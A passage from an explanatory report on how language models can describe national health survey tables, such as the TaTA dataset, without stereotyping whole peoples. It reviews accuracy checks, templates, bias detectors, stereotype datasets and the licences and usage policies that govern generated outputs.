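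Later models are much more accurate. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to write 20 statements about each of 100 small invented tables, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Each model then wrote a short program to test its own statements. For "most", the program counts the rows and checks that more than half fit the statement. People checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

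| Model | Statements that people judged true | Verdicts on which program and people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The weakest model's statements referred only to things in the tables, yet nearly half of them were false. A filter therefore needs to do more than check that a sentence's names and numbers appear in the table. When the programs were wrong, they usually rejected a true statement, for example by treating "most" as "all". For a filter, this is a better error than accepting a false statement, though it could remove useful sentences.

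If a table shows that 40% of women in X married before 18, such a program will reject "most women in X married before 18". But it can't test the generic statement "women in X marry young", because that statement has no fixed threshold. A developer could address this by having the program reject every claim about a people that doesn't state a quantity. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on health reports.

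Real health data are harder for models to describe than 15-row tables. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had models write captions for health charts from Our World in Data and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.53 errors per caption, and the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 0.99. A far smaller Qwen model averaged 0.36 after training on examples that a larger model had written. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

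The human annotators in that study agreed closely on factual errors but far less on what was misleading. This makes slant harder to measure, because a caption with a badly chosen comparison would count as misleading rather than wrong.

Automatic scoring also remains a problem. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia tables too recent for the models to have memorised. Two standard scores had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 with the number of errors people counted, while a language model acting as judge reached 0.53. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) reports that extra training can bring a model's text closer to human descriptions without necessarily reducing its factual errors.

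In the FreshTab tests, a model wrote that a film had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only that film's awards. A model writing a country report could make the same mistake by calling a country's rate the highest in the region when its table covers only that country.

### Why a fully supported sentence can still stereotype

An attribution check compares one sentence with one table, so a report that mentions only the five worst of a table's ten indicators still passes. The check also doesn't test what readers infer. An accurate sentence about partner violence in Mali passes even if it leads them to think that Malian men are violent.

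A strict check can even remove helpful context. If the table has no world average and no note on under-reporting, a sentence that mentions either will fail. Relaxing the check would also let in explanations the model has made up, so it would be safer to add the world average and the note to the table before giving it to the model.

### Templates and rules about content

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps for the numbers and names. It guarantees that Hungary and Mali get the same words for the same figures, so the name of a country can't change the tone. But writing enough templates takes time, and the text can sound stiff.

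Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, used language models to build a rule-based program that generates text. One model designs the program, another writes the code, and others test it and find faults. The finished program runs without a language model. Experts checked 100 of its outputs and found no invented facts, whereas 5% of the outputs from Llama 3.3 70B contained serious inventions. Both systems left something out in 6% of cases, and about a fifth of each system's outputs were clumsy.

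The researchers also highlighted a random word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that had produced it. They succeeded every time, in under ten seconds on average. An editor who objects to "only" in "only 18% of women" could have an engineer delete it from the code, but an engineer can't make that kind of edit inside a language model. The programs broke easily, however, and some failed on unfamiliar date formats. The tests used simple facts, such as where a person was born, so a program for survey tables might do worse.

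Any slant in a template's wording is repeated in every report that uses it. If someone writes "only" into the sentence about home ownership, the word will appear in the reports on all the countries. Someone also has to decide which indicators get a template.

Rules about content can go into a template or into a model's instructions. A fertility report might read:

*In the 2008–09 survey, Kenya's fertility rate was 4.6 children per woman. It ranged from 2.8 in Nairobi to 5.9 in North Eastern province. The national rate was 4.9 in the 2003 survey and 6.7 in 1989, the first in the series.*

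The date matters because Kenya's 2022 survey put the rate at 3.4. For a percentage, the template would also have to state the denominator, such as women aged 15 to 49 who have ever had a partner. A program can easily check that the date and denominator are present.

Giving the range within the country reminds readers that Kenyans differ. The best support for including it comes from the experiments in which charts of individuals made personal explanations somewhat less attractive, but those experiments tested charts rather than sentences. The range can also shift the stereotype to a smaller group. Most people in Kenya's former North Eastern province are ethnic Somalis, so a reader may form a view of Somalis instead of Kenyans.

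A rule for comparisons prevents a model from comparing one country with Denmark and another with its poorest neighbour. But if the rule allowed comparison only with the previous survey, Jordan's 2009 report would have shown that child mortality had risen by a third. Adding the first survey, from 1990, would have shown that the rate was still well below the 1990 level. For comparisons between countries, I would use the median of all countries with a survey in the past five years. Half the countries will always look worse than the median, but nobody will have picked the comparison to suit a particular country.

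These rules make reports longer, and some users won't want them. Someone who asks where stunting is most common needs a ranking. The system can provide one with survey years and margins of error, and mark countries whose rates are too close to tell apart.

### Detecting generalisations

A developer who lets a model write freely can check the text with a detector for generalisations about groups. In *GeniL*, Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for training one. They took pairs of groups and traits from an existing collection of stereotypes, such as "French" and "rude", and searched web text for sentences containing both. Three annotators judged whether each sentence generalised about a group and, if so, whether it promoted the generalisation or only mentioned it, as in "people think the French are very rude". The dataset has over 50,000 sentences in nine languages.

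On average, 5.9% of the sentences generalised. A filter that blocked every sentence containing both words would therefore be wrong more than nine times out of ten, and it would block much of a report on violence.

The trained detectors did much better, but not well enough to work alone. Their scores combine how many generalisations a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores about 6. The best detector scored 58 overall, 67 in English and only 18 in Bengali. Adding machine-translated English examples to the training data was a poor substitute for sentences annotated by speakers of each language. None of TaTA's four sub-Saharan languages is in the dataset.

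Generalisations are probably rarer in health reports than in these web sentences, so a larger share of a detector's flags would be wrong. Suppose a detector finds 36 of the 60 generalisations in 1,000 web sentences and wrongly flags 24 other sentences. If it is equally accurate on 1,000 report sentences with only 10 generalisations, it will find 6 and wrongly flag about 25. An editor could check all 31, but a chatbot that deleted them automatically would mostly delete harmless text.

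Davani and colleagues also note that the dataset doesn't cover generalisations that are implicit or spread over several sentences. In their example, a sentence about a man meeting a French person at a station is followed by "Of course, he was rude!" A report that mentions a country's religion just before its rate of violence would probably go undetected for the same reason.

### Stereotypes gathered in four African countries

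Detectors and tests rely on lists of known stereotypes, and most of these lists come from outside Africa. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) collected stereotypes by telephone from 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Two organisations working in the region recruited participants using quotas for the main ethnic groups. Interviewers spoke each participant's preferred language and asked for 10 to 15 common stereotypes, with no more than three about any one group. Participants also rated how offensive and how widespread each stereotype was.

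The resulting dataset has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá, the four that TaTA covers. More than half of the English entries concern ethnic groups, and another 382 concern regions or states. This supports the worry about regional figures, because a report that avoids stereotyping Kenyans may still repeat stereotypes that some Kenyans hold about one another.

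The researchers then tested six models with pairs of sentences, one mentioning a stereotypical trait and the other a group. The model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other. The inference is never valid, so accepting it counts as endorsing the stereotype. The table shows how often the three newest models did this, first in English and then in the African language.

| Stereotypes from | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
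|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (Swahili) | 22.0%, 17.0% | 28.5%, 26.9% | 36.2%, 38.8% |
| Ghana (Akan) | 9.3%, 19.5% | 14.1%, 29.5% | 21.4%, 34.4% |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 7.8%, 16.8% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 18.7%, 30.7% |
| South Africa (Zulu) | 4.5%, 4.2% | 12.1%, 17.8% | 16.0%, 18.6% |

In nine of the twelve comparisons, the rate was higher in the African language. Some of the difference may be because models understand those languages less well, and the rates alone don't distinguish stereotyping from a general tendency to accept bad inferences. They are still high enough to make testing a generator only in English inadequate.

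SAFARI records stereotypes that people in four countries hear at home. A Danish reader may have different ideas about Kenyans, so a developer would also need a list from the places where the reports will be read. Verma and colleagues also warn against using their dataset to declare a model free of bias.

### Changing the prompt or the model

In an early attempt to make GPT-2 write more positively about certain nationalities, Venkit and colleagues used adversarial triggering, which means adding words to a prompt to steer the output. They put "hopeful" or "hardworking" in front of each nationality. The average sentiment rose from −0.728 to 0.170 for stories about South Sudanese people and from 0.375 to 0.672 for stories about French people, which narrowed the gap between them by about half.

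"Hardworking South Sudanese people" is itself a generalisation about a people. The researchers measured only how positive the stories were, and a health report can become more positive by playing down deaths. The method addresses negative tone, a symptom that mattered in GPT-2's stories, but it would be a poor choice for reports on survey data.

Developers now rely mainly on preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This has made open insults much rarer but has had less effect on subtler associations. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback described Black Americans favourably when asked about them directly. But when given texts in African American English, the models still linked the writers to negative traits and less prestigious jobs.

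Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported a similar split in 2025. They asked eight models that did well on ordinary bias tests to match words with names or groups, and found stereotypical patterns involving race, gender, religion and health. Neither study was about nationality, but Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same kind of gap between its answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, and its stories for StereoTales.

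An association found in a word-matching task may never affect a model's summary of a table, because the table gives the model better information. Only a test of the summaries themselves, such as the earlier proposal to exchange country names, would show whether it does.

A developer can also instruct the model not to be biased. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differed in age, race and gender. Telling it that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced the differences in its answers. That is desirable for loan decisions, but a health report has to preserve real differences between countries, and in the tests of difference awareness, similar instructions often made models overlook them. A narrower instruction, such as "do not explain a figure by culture or religion unless the source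 does", is less likely to cause that problem, though this is a guess.

### Softening the words

Another idea is to have a model replace emotional words with milder ones. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tried this on ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal American news channel MSNBC. OpenAI's o3-mini kept the argument but softened the wording, for instance by changing "attack" to "criticism". Then 176 conservative readers each saw all ten headlines, some in the original wording and some softened.

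Softening the headlines lowered the bias that readers perceived by 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which could easily be chance, and didn't change how much they trusted the headlines. When 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, which news readers normally don't, they rated the softened ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1.

The researchers also used six language models to simulate the readers. All six predicted a clear reduction in perceived bias, of 0.24 to 0.44 points. A developer who had tested the change only on simulated readers would have adopted a fix that didn't work on real ones.

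Deeper rewriting was more effective. In a second experiment, where the model could restructure the headlines and attribute claims to critics, conservatives perceived less bias and trusted the headlines more, and liberals didn't trust them less. But deeper rewriting also risks changing facts, which a health report must preserve. When other conservatives compared the original and rewritten headlines, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, compared with 24% for simple softening.

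People who dislike MSNBC may see bias in almost anything it publishes, so readers without strong views on a country might react differently to softer wording. Perceived bias is also only part of the problem. In the maths experiments described earlier, readers didn't rate the slanted sentences as biased, but similar wording shifted their answers about ability. Deleting "only" from a sentence about home ownership could therefore change what people conclude even if they never notice the word.

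### Review by people from the countries described

People who live in a country can notice things that outsiders miss, such as a translation that sounds insulting or a region's name that everyone there reads as an ethnic label. There is little direct evidence on how much their review improves generated reports, but the work on SAFARI gives an idea of what such review involves.

Many of SAFARI's interviewers spoke the local languages fluently but couldn't write them well, and standard keyboards lack some of the necessary characters. So they took notes in English for every language except Swahili, and professional linguists translated the notes back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English, so a reviewer who sees only an English draft may underestimate a problem in the Hausa version. SAFARI's interviews also left out people without a phone or a reliable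 connection, who are often the people a health survey most needs to describe fairly.

FreshTab's annotators received £9 for a task of about an hour. At that rate, paying five people in each of 90 countries to spend four hours reviewing a report would cost £16,200. Skilled reviewers should get more, and recruiting, translating and settling disagreements would probably cost more than paying the reviewers. Some reviewers may also find it distressing to read page after page about violence or dead children in their own country.

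A reviewer's nationality doesn't guarantee fairness. SAFARI's participants reported stereotypes that circulate in their own countries, and someone from Nairobi may not notice a slight against people in the north-east. Reviewers should therefore come from several regions and include women, particularly for reports on violence. Because an official may want to hide a bad figure, reviewers should be able to change the wording but not the numbers.

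Nobody can review every chatbot answer before the user sees it. Reviewers can approve templates once for each language, then read a sample of the freely written answers every few months. This is another reason to use templates for the most sensitive subjects.

### A specification for a country health report generator

The following draft is for a system that answers questions from national survey tables.

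| Requirement | What evidence supports | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks every number and every word such as "most" against the table | Good accuracy with strong models on small invented tables | That it will work on full survey tables |
| Templates state the figures on HIV, fertility and violence | No invented facts in a small test on simpler data | That identical wording reduces stereotyping |
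| Every claim about a people states a quantity | Experiments in which readers inflated generic statements | That a filter can enforce this without spoiling the text |
| Each figure has its survey year, denominator and any published margin of error | Past surveys show how much rates change | That readers will use the details |
| The report gives the range within the country | Small effects in chart experiments | That the benefit outweighs the risk to regional groups |
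| Comparisons follow a fixed rule | Experiments in which the standard of comparison changed readers' answers | The choice of first survey, previous survey and median |
| The system gives no cause that its sources don't support | A survey rate alone can't establish a cause | How much outside research to allow |
| Testers put the same figures under different country names before each release | Older models changed their tone with the name | How large a difference to tolerate |
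| A detector flags sentences for an editor but doesn't delete them | Detectors still make many errors | How many flags an editor can handle |
| Real readers test changes in wording | Simulated readers overestimated the effect of softening | Which readers to recruit |
| People from the country approve templates and read samples in their own languages | Almost none on reports of this kind | The whole arrangement |

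Suppose a user asks this system whether men in X are violent. It should neither refuse nor answer yes or no. It could reply: *In the 2023 survey, 30% of women aged 15 to 49 who had ever had a partner reported violence from one. The survey does not show what share of men were violent, or why.*

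## Rules on how the outputs may be used

Even a carefully designed report generator cannot control how a sentence is used once someone has copied it, so protection then depends on rules for the people who use it. The TaTA team asked users not to turn the outputs into value judgements, but nobody is obliged to follow that rule.

### The status of TaTA's request

The request appears in both TaTA's paper and its data card, a structured document that records a dataset's origin, contents, limits and suitable uses. In the card's "Unsuited Applications" field, the team repeated its warning and called value judgements "discouraged". The question for that field is about models whose predictions the public may see, so the team was answering a question about public use, even though its reply mentions only an "intended academic use".

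The team published the dataset under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy, change and sell the data if they credit the makers and release adapted versions under the same licence. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, which compares common licences, lists this one as having no restrictions on use. A company could train a model on TaTA, use it to rank nations by their worth and sell the results without breaking the licence, although this would go against the team's wishes.

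The TaTA team can't withdraw the licence from people who comply with it, although it can ask them to remove its name from the credits. The share-alike condition requires new versions to keep the same terms, so someone who improves TaTA can't add a ban on stereotyping.

The licence may not cover generated reports. Copyright generally doesn't protect facts such as a mortality rate, and lawyers disagree about whether a model is an adaptation of the data it was trained on.

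Other datasets on sensitive subjects have similar rules. The Argentine foundation Vía Libre released the *HESEIA Sentence Bias Dataset* (2026), a collection of stereotypes, under the same licence, with a separate field for special constraints.

In TaTA's card, the team also answered "no" when asked whether the dataset had any documented social biases. The question covered only documented biases, so later users can't take the answer as evidence that the dataset has none. When asked whether the people who wrote the text were representative, the team acknowledged that the US-funded programme may have presented the data with "implicit western biases". Anyone who trains a model on TaTA therefore has good reason to check its wording.

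The card also records that TaTA has no maintenance plan, so readers in 2026 should assume that the card's answers describe what the team knew in 2022.

### What data cards can achieve

TaTA's card follows a template from GEM, a project that sets shared tests for text generation. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei, Gehrmann and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed the template. They wanted dataset makers to think about their choices and users to judge whether a dataset suited their purpose. They also warned that researchers might try to justify harmful work by documenting the harm without addressing it.

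That criticism only partly applies to TaTA. The team named a risk that nobody had measured, and the dataset had a clear benefit for African languages. But the card contains no advice on how to reduce the risk, such as keeping the survey year in every sentence.

A card also has to reach the right people. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) points out that tools for documenting datasets bring no benefit unless people use them, and little if the documentation is hard to find or lacks detail. A developer who downloads TaTA may read its card, but a person who asks a chatbot about child deaths in Mali will not see it, and the chatbot's makers may not have used TaTA at all.

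### Licences that restrict behaviour

Some developers put rules on use into the licence. Researchers proposed these behavioural-use licences, often called Responsible AI Licenses or RAIL, in 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 collections of software and models had one by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 of them had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted how the model may be used.

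An influential licence from BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, bans using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". People who adapt the model may choose different terms for their version, but they must keep at least the same restrictions on use. TaTA's licence, by contrast, prevents later users from adding restrictions.

A campaign that used such a model to write that men from X are dangerous might break the ban on disparagement. A court would first have to decide whether "others" includes a whole people. A developer could settle that with a clearer clause, such as one that forbids using the outputs to disparage the people of a country or region. Copying TaTA's wording would be a mistake, because it would also forbid judgements about conditions and policies.

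It is also unclear who could enforce the clause. The blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. This raises the question of whether the victim, BigScience or only the company in between could sue. The problem is worse with a stereotype, because the harm is spread over millions of people, none of whom agreed to the licence or can easily show how the text affected them.

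In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that AI companies' terms of use are as enforceable as the companies suggest, and point to many cases in which people have repeatedly broken them. They think courts have good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, since private terms can discourage honest research and restrict competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

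A law binds even people who never accepted a licence. But a law against unfair conclusions about a people would be dangerous, because a government could use it against anyone who published an embarrassing statistic. Many countries ban incitement to hatred against national or ethnic groups, but these bans often would not cover a leaflet that pairs a true figure with a suggestive photograph.

### Conditions on access

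Data providers can also control use by making people agree to conditions before they get the data. Researchers who want the individual records behind a DHS survey have to register and describe their project. They promise not to try to identify anyone interviewed and not to share the files without permission.

Those conditions protect the women who answered the questions but do little to protect the country's reputation, because anyone can read the published tables without registering, and TaTA and the DHS assistant both use published figures. Applying the same conditions to the tables would make no sense, because ministries, journalists and voters need them, and a campaign could still quote a newspaper that had quoted them.

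A stereotype collection is a better candidate for restricted access. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 300 stereotypes from 37 regions in 16 languages, collected so that developers could test their models. Users must agree to use the dataset only for evaluation and analysis, never to train a language model, and must describe how they intend to use it.

The team made access harder for languages with fewer resources, such as Bengali and Marathi. In a language with little text online, a few hundred stereotypes, and the many more that a program could generate from them, would make up a larger share of the text that models learn from. The condition is therefore meant to prevent one kind of amplification, in which a later model learns the stereotypes from its training data. TaTA couldn't ban training, since its purpose is to train models, but a developer could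 ask that nobody add its *generated* sentences to a general training collection.

Restricted access at least makes people read the conditions. It also gives the makers a list of users whom they can contact if they discover a problem. There is no published evidence yet on how many SHADES users keep their promise, and the makers would struggle to find out, because most companies don't disclose their training data.

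### What chatbot companies forbid

Most people who generate country reports will use a commercial chatbot, so the provider's usage policy applies to them. The three largest American providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all ban hateful content. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 also ban political campaigning and automating important decisions about migration without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans promoting discrimination based on national origin. It also requires a qualified person to check automatically generated journalism for the public before publication, and the publisher to label it as AI-assisted. Google's policy of December 2024 bans content that hides its AI origin in order to deceive, but it may allow exceptions to its bans for educational, scientific or artistic work.

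None of these policies forbids value judgements about a country or unfair generalisations about its people. This is sensible, because enforcing such a ban would require a company to monitor many ordinary conversations about politics and travel.

Companies can enforce their rules better than the makers of a dataset can. They can train the model to refuse, scan requests automatically and close accounts. But they can't see what the user does with the answer. A request for the share of women in a given country who married before 18 looks the same whether it comes from a lawyer or a propagandist. Companies also can't supervise anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

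| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaTA's data card | Nobody | Nothing, though it discourages value judgements | Nobody |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | People who share or adapt the dataset | Omitting credit or changing the terms | The copyright holder |
| Behavioural-use licence | People who use or pass on the model | Listed uses, such as harassment | The licensor, and possibly others |
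| DHS terms for individual records | Registered researchers | Identifying respondents or sharing files without permission | The DHS Program |
| SHADES access terms | People who request the dataset | Training language models on it | The dataset's makers |
| Chatbot usage policy | Account holders | Hate, deception and some unsupervised uses | The company |

### Whether people comply

Nobody seems to have checked whether TaTA's users followed its request. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), a study of nearly 1,000 papers about datasets of faces and people. One of the datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild, had no licence, but in 2019 its makers added a disclaimer that nobody should use it to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for commercial purposes. The study found four commercial systems that were advertised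 with their scores on the dataset. Like TaTA's request, the disclaimer had no legal weight, and the companies may never have read it.

Two other datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, disappeared from their official websites in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited them, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or versions of it 54 times, and DukeMTMC 73 times. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were around 270 and 365. Researchers mostly used modified copies, which stayed online. The datasets' makers hadn't clearly told people to stop using them, so some researchers may not have known there was a problem.

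Licences work somewhat better in principle, but people often lose or change them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited over 1,800 text datasets and found that more than 70% of the licences on popular hosting sites were unspecified. It also compared the licences listed on Hugging Face with those the datasets' creators had chosen, and found that 66% fell into a different category of permitted use, often a more permissive one.

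More recent studies follow licences from datasets to models to finished applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked at each step separately. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 complete chains.

| Study | Type of licence | Step | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Non-commercial (MS-Celeb-1M) | Dataset to model | 3 of 21 |
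| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Share-alike | Dataset to model | 3.9% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Share-alike | Dataset to application | 4.7% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Behavioural-use | Model to application | 4.2% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Permissive | Dataset to application | 95.1% |

TaTA's licence is share-alike, so even its few real conditions would probably be lost before anyone built an application. Most software developers choose a permissive licence anyway, which usually matches the dataset's by default, so the high figure for permissive licences doesn't show that developers are following the dataset's terms.

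Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 had dropped its behavioural terms. The researchers compared licence labels, which show whether a restriction is passed on to the next user but not whether anyone did what it forbids. Users are unlikely to follow a restriction that is no longer in the licence they receive. It is also legally unclear whether a dataset's share-alike condition applies to a model trained on it.

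The actual situation may be better or worse, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and nobody can trace the rest this way. Even a conscientious user can have trouble finding the licence terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 3.5% of the datasets and 4.2% of the models with a permissive label included the full licence text.

Finding a forbidden use is harder still. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking whether people obey behavioural clauses as "severely lacking". A program can search public code for a model's name, but it can't detect whether a sentence the model wrote has appeared on a leaflet. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or restricted access as well as licences. That could work for a company that sells a report generator to newspapers, but it would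 do little about a sentence that a newspaper had already printed.

### The older model from official statistics

Government statisticians faced the misuse of accurate figures long before language models existed. The UN Statistical Commission adopted its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Statistical agencies publish their figures for everyone, and the fourth principle entitles them "to comment on erroneous interpretation and misuse of statistics". It gives them no power to forbid any use of the figures.

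A British case shows the value and the limits of that right. In September 2017 David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, wrote publicly to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, about his claim that Brexit would free up roughly £350 million a week. Norgrove called it "a clear misuse of official statistics". Newspapers reported the rebuke widely, and people who disputed the claim could quote an independent authority. Johnson rejected the criticism and continued to defend the figure.

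Britain also regulates the commentary that statisticians write themselves. Under its Code of Practice for Statistics, last revised in 2025, official commentary must be impartial and kept separate from what ministers say about the figures. This is close to TaTA's request that models "neutrally report" a table, but in Britain the Office for Statistics Regulation checks compliance and can withhold or remove the accreditation that marks a set of statistics as trustworthy.

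Guidance on generative AI has begun to extend these duties to machine-written text. At the end of 2023, the UN Economic Commission for Europe published a white paper on the uses and risks of language models in official statistics. The British government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. For a statistical office, that would reasonably include having a statistician read a generated national report before publication. Neither document tells the public how to use generated reports.

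The official model depends on an agency with enough staff and independence to speak up. Many of the offices that carry out DHS surveys have lost funding, and some work under governments that do not want to draw attention to figures on violence. An office in X is also unlikely to notice a leaflet in Denmark unless someone sends it a copy. The DHS Program could help by publishing an address for complaints and replying to them together with the country's office.

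### Giving authority to the people described

In all these arrangements, the people who appear in the tables have almost no say. McMillan-Major and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders, who can read the documentation but may have no direct control over how anyone uses the data.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles for Indigenous peoples, many of whom had seen outsiders collect data about them and use it to portray them as a problem. It argued that the open data movement paid too little attention to power and history. Under the second principle, Indigenous peoples should have authority over data about themselves, including a part in deciding who may use it and for what.

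A few AI projects have moved partway in this direction. SIL International, a Christian organisation that works on minority languages, wrote a behavioural-use licence for models of Indigenous languages. According to the RAIL Initiative, the licence is meant to prevent later uses that might harm the communities that speak them. But SIL governs the licence, so the communities are protected by it but have no authority over it. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, as an example of the extra care that some languages may need.

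The principles are harder to apply to a country. A Māori tribe has recognised institutions that can speak for it, though its members may disagree. A country's people are represented mainly by their government, which may want to hide how many women report violence. If the government could veto use of the data in its people's name, women who told interviewers about their husbands' violence could lose the main benefit of having done so.

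A limited form of authority avoids most of this danger. Women's organisations and regional groups could review the wording of reports on their region and have a right to attach a comment to any that are published, while the figures stayed open. This would give them much less control than CARE calls for, and some of its supporters would object that commenting is a weak substitute for the power to decide. For national surveys, though, the case against a veto seems stronger.

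### A student, a newsroom and a propagandist

Suppose a student, a newspaper and a propagandist each use a chatbot to write about the earlier finding that 40% of young women in X had married or moved in with a partner before they were 18. The student, in a hurry, turns the answer into "families in X marry off their daughters" for an essay. The newspaper's software automatically publishes a paragraph and a headline whenever a new survey appears. The propagandist wants readers to fear men from X.

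| Instrument | Student | Newsroom | Propagandist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data card | Never sees it | Its developers might read it | Ignores it |
| Open licence such as CC BY-SA | Has no bearing on the essay | Allows commercial use | Allows the use |
| Behavioural-use licence | Probably doesn't break it | Can be held to it, if the model has one | May break it, but is hard to catch |
| Access terms | Don't cover published tables | Don't cover published tables | Don't cover published tables |
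| Chatbot usage policy | Rarely applies | May require an editor and a label | Can block hateful text, but not a plain figure |
| Codes for official statistics | Provide better commentary to copy | Support a request for a correction | Support a public reply |
| CARE principles | Could improve the standard wording | Could add a comment from people in X | Have no force alone |

The student doesn't want to mislead anyone, so punishment would be pointless and a reminder might be enough. The chatbot could print one under the figure: *This estimate is based on interviews with women in 2023. It does not describe every family in X or show why people married.* Unlike TaTA's card, this note would reach the student at the moment of copying. Nobody has tested whether such a note changes what students write, and people ignore many notices. A teacher who asks where the claim came from would probably help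 more.

Rules are most likely to work on the newsroom, because it has a contract with the company that supplies the model, a public name and a reputation to lose. If it uses Claude, publishing without an editor's review would break Anthropic's policy. The statistical office in X can ask for a correction if the headline presents past marriages as a current rate. Press regulation may help less than expected. The code that most British newspapers follow bans prejudicial references to an *individual's* race or religion but doesn't cover groups, so a complaint about "families in X" would have to be about accuracy.

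That contract could also make the earlier specification for a report generator binding and name an editor who must answer complaints. The supplier could check a sample of published articles each month.

Rules on outputs affect the propagandist least, although this is the person the word "amplify" most naturally brings to mind. OpenAI's policy would forbid using ChatGPT to write the leaflet if it were for a political campaign, and most commercial models would not produce openly hateful text, but the propagandist can write the leaflet without a model. The remaining remedy is for someone with better information to reply quickly in public, for instance by explaining that the figure describes women's ages at marriage and that the rate has since fallen. If X's next survey has been cancelled, its statistical office won't know whether the rate has fallen.
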